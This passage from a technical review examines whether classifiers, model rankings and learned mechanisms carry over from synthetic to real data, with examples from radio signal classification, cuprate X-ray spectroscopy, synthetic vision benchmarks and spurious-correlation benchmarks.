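An omitted path can't be the whole explanation. Training on Scholl's clean signals, which also had no simulated path, still gave accuracies eight times better than guessing, and RadioML 2018 does simulate fading. The classes probably matter as well. Many of Scholl's signal types differ in symbol rate, bandwidth or rhythm, and these differences can survive a lot of distortion. Some RadioML types differ only in how finely they divide amplitude and phase, which a slightly nonlinear amplifier could blur. Scholl also designed the generator for one use, with the same sampling rate as the recordings and a realistic range of filters, whereas RadioML is a general-purpose collection.

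Even the noise levels are hard to compare, because Scholl counts the noise in the whole recorded band, while Joly and colleagues count only the noise in the part the signal occupies. For a signal that fills 1% of the band, the two definitions differ by 20 dB.

The synthetic training was still useful. When Joly and colleagues trained networks on transmitted signals, those pretrained on RadioML did at least as well as those that started from random weights, and the advantage was clearest when there were few transmitted examples. The pretrained networks had evidently learned something that real signals share with synthetic ones, although they could not classify the real signals without further training.

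### Using a mismatch to test the signal model

When a network trained on synthetic data fails on real signals, engineers usually try to improve the generator, but physicists may be more interested in using the failure to test the theory behind it. *Machine-learning test of the single-ion model for dd excitations in cuprates* (Zinouyeva, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a network in this way to study two copper oxides. When X-rays scatter from such a material, some lose energy by moving an electron vacancy in a copper ion from one orbital to another. The single-ion model treats each copper ion as isolated. It predicts three peaks at fixed energies and the area of each peak at every measurement angle, but the values of those energies have to come from the measured spectra.

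The researchers estimated the energies in two ways. The first was a conventional fit, which adjusted the peaks' positions, widths and skew until the calculated curve matched the data. The second was a neural network trained on 300,000 imaginary materials, each with four noisy spectra generated from the single-ion model. The network outputs energies and peak shapes instead of a class.

For YBa₂Cu₃O₆, the two methods put the peaks in the same order, and in one series of measurements the peak energies agreed to within 0.02 electronvolts (eV). For La₂CuO₄, the methods disagreed. The fit placed one peak at 1.63 eV in both series, while the network placed it at 1.84 eV in one and 1.57 eV in the other. The fit was also unstable, moving this peak to 1.85 eV when the researchers made all three peaks symmetric.

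Zinouyeva and colleagues argue that a fit can match a measured curve even when the physics is wrong, because changes in width and skew can compensate for a peak in the wrong place. The network was trained only on spectra that the single-ion model can produce, so its output should be stable only if the measured spectra resemble the training spectra. They conclude that the single-ion model is incomplete for La₂CuO₄.

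An unstable answer alone would be weak evidence for this, since flawed measurements could also cause one. The other material serves as a control, because the same network gave stable energies for its spectra, which came from the same instrument. But the model does not fully describe YBa₂Cu₃O₆ either. In the main measurements of both materials, the network estimated the skew of one peak at 0.45 to 0.49, just below the generator's maximum of 0.5. Estimates so close to the limit suggest that the real peaks have shapes the generator could not produce.

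### Whether rankings carry over

A generator can be wrong in some respects and still rank classifiers correctly. At every amplitude in the two-tone task, comparing power over the whole window works better than comparing it over half the window, so a generator with unrealistic amplitudes would still rank these two rules correctly.

Giving every generated wave the same phase would do more damage. At an amplitude of 0.5, a rule that matched the input to those exact waves would have an error rate of 0.6%, compared with 2.2% for the power comparison. On real signals with random phases, the power comparison would still have an error rate of 2.2%, but the matching rule's would rise to 50%. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) studies the general conditions under which models rank in the same order on two different distributions.

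*Measuring the quality of Synthetic data for use in competitions* (2018) proposes measuring agreement between synthetic and real data as the share of pairwise model comparisons that have the same winner on both. Four models make six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the agreement from 100% to 83%. The paper warns that including many variants of one method can distort this figure. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) argues that a synthetic benchmark must at least preserve the order of models, even if the scores differ.

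*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) tested four vision models on drone images of road debris. All four scored lower on synthetic images than on real ones, but they ranked in the same order on both. Four models have 24 possible orders, so the rankings would match by chance about 4% of the time. Only first place was secure. Google's Gemini ranked first in all 10,000 random subsets of the synthetic images, but the full order matched the real one in 71% of them. The types of error also changed, and every model made more false detections on synthetic images.

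*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) tested in one experiment whether trained networks and rankings carry over from synthetic to real images. The real images were photographs of objects on a robotic arm, in over a million combinations of seven factors such as colour, shape and camera height. The synthetic images showed the same scenes in two styles, one crude and one almost identical to the photographs. The networks were autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, and their task was to represent the seven factors separately.

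Networks trained on either kind of graphics did poorly on the photographs, but the graphics were still useful for choosing a method and its settings. The method and settings that did best on the realistic graphics beat a random choice on real photographs 72% of the time, compared with 78% for the crude graphics and 50% expected by chance. Even a choice based on photographs would not win every time, because the comparison also varied the random seed and the scoring method. With only 90 networks per dataset, the difference between 72% and 78% is weak evidence that crude graphics are better for making this choice.

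A ranking can also exaggerate small differences. In *Synthics*, Vepsäläinen (2026) generated equations that resemble those in physics textbooks and used data from them to choose among 20 settings for a method based on decision trees. On held-out physics equations, the chosen setting ranked 6th on average, as good as a choice made on the held-out equations themselves. Settings chosen with random equations ranked 10th. But the average loss from not using the best setting, measured as a share of the variance, was 0.007 for the physics-like equations and 0.009 for the random ones, so the added realism made little difference. The held-out data also came from formulas, not measurements, which makes this an easier test than most.

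Learned generators can bias the choice of model. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) found that selecting models by their scores on data from a neural generator favoured complex networks, which could copy the generator's mistakes and did worse on real data. More synthetic data made the problem worse. The dispute over jet generators is partly about the same weakness.

#### Disagreement among benchmarks

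Rankings of network designs can also change between natural datasets. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 designs on several collections of images. Performance on ImageNet was a decent guide to performance on some of them, but on three others, some of the best designs for ImageNet did extremely poorly. If rankings on a synthetic benchmark differ from those on one natural dataset, the benchmark may therefore still be as good a guide as another natural dataset.

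Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found similar disagreement among benchmarks for methods meant to stop networks from using shortcuts. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, a network's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and shortcut, such as water birds on land. Among 22 methods, the best on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different surroundings.

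Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for such a benchmark. Ordinary training must do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and the benchmark must agree with other benchmarks that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they compare an ordinary network with one whose training gives more weight to examples from small groups:

K = log [ P(labels | inputs, reweighted network) / P(labels | inputs, ordinary network) ].

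The researchers calculated both probabilities on the worst group. A large K means the shortcut is a major reason for the ordinary network's mistakes. K is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, which makes the disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++ less surprising. To check the measure, they strengthened the correlation between bird and background in Waterbirds, and K rose. When they added noise to the backgrounds, K fell.

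They advise calculating K for a new dataset and using the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest K. In their test, this gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets. But most gains were small, and on one dataset it did 7.7 percentage points worse than a method chosen for its average over all valid benchmarks. Across the eight datasets, matching by K did about half a percentage point worse than that simpler choice. The study therefore gives good evidence that benchmarks measure different things, but weaker evidence that K can identify the right benchmark.

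### Whether mechanisms carry over

Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on their synthetic images first learn the class with the most distinctive frequencies, whether these are low or high. To see whether the same happens with photographs, they compared the average spectra of ten ImageNet classes. Zebras have more energy than the other classes at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbirds have less at nearly all frequencies. In the first 1,200 training steps, the network generally recognised these two classes better than the rest.

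This matches the synthetic result but covers only two classes. The researchers also did not test whether changing the photographs' spectra changed the order of learning, so zebras may be easy to learn for another reason. Hermann and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a mechanism carries over to real data, because they directly changed the availability of a feature by blurring or removing the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

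A synthetic test may correctly predict that a network will rely on a shortcut in real data without showing whether this will do any harm. In 2025, Wang and colleagues looked for frequency shortcuts that used only about 5% of the spectrum of ImageNet photographs. Many of these shortcuts corresponded to textures. They were compatible with good accuracy on unfamiliar test images that kept most of the texture, but they hindered recognition of cartoons and sketches.

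A network's preference for a feature such as texture or shape seems to depend heavily on the data. Burgert and colleagues trained the same network design on datasets from three fields and suppressed one feature at a time. Networks for ordinary photographs depended most on local shape, those for most medical images more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images more on texture. The training method also mattered. When local shape was disrupted, the standard network kept only 28% of its accuracy, while the same design trained with a modern method kept 62% and people kept 76%.

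These differences fit the idea that networks use whatever features are predictive and easy to extract in their training data. They do not test it, because the researchers did not measure how predictive or easy to extract each feature was in the datasets. Suppression also underestimates reliance on redundant features, as do other tests that remove one feature at a time. This may have especially affected the comparison with people, because most of the images used in it were those a ResNet50 had classified with the greatest confidence, and such images probably contain several cues to the same class.

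### The case for and against simple generators

The main argument for a simple generator is that it isolates causes. Scholl could trace gains on real signals to particular simulated effects because consecutive training sets differed in only one respect. In the spectroscopy benchmark, adding and removing a single component showed that batch normalisation lowers accuracy. Joly and colleagues compared whole datasets, which shows how large a gap is but not where it comes from. A simple generator can also be just as useful for choosing a method, as the crude graphics of the robotic arm showed.

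The argument against assuming that synthetic results hold for real data is that real features are numerous, correlated and often unnamed. The drop from 61.4% to 23.2% is good evidence for this, because RadioML already simulates several of the effects engineers know to be important. Unnamed features also limit measures such as K, which requires someone to label the suspected shortcut in every image. K became unreliable when Bell and colleagues corrupted those labels. A preference measured with two clean features may also change when there are many. In Paren's experiments, several weak features interfered with the use of a strong one.

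Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different claims. Researchers can use an unrealistic generator to find a mechanism, as long as they then test that mechanism on natural data. A network that has to work on real signals needs a generator that reproduces every effect that matters, and a simple generator can't show whether any are missing.

Researchers could check the list by applying Scholl's procedure to RadioML. They would add amplifier distortion, oscillator errors and echoes one at a time, retraining after each addition and testing on the recordings from the shielded room. If accuracy stopped rising well below that of a network trained on recordings, the gap would suggest that the generator still lacked something important. Because they could tune the generator to the quirks of one room, they would also need recordings from a second site that they had not used for tuning.
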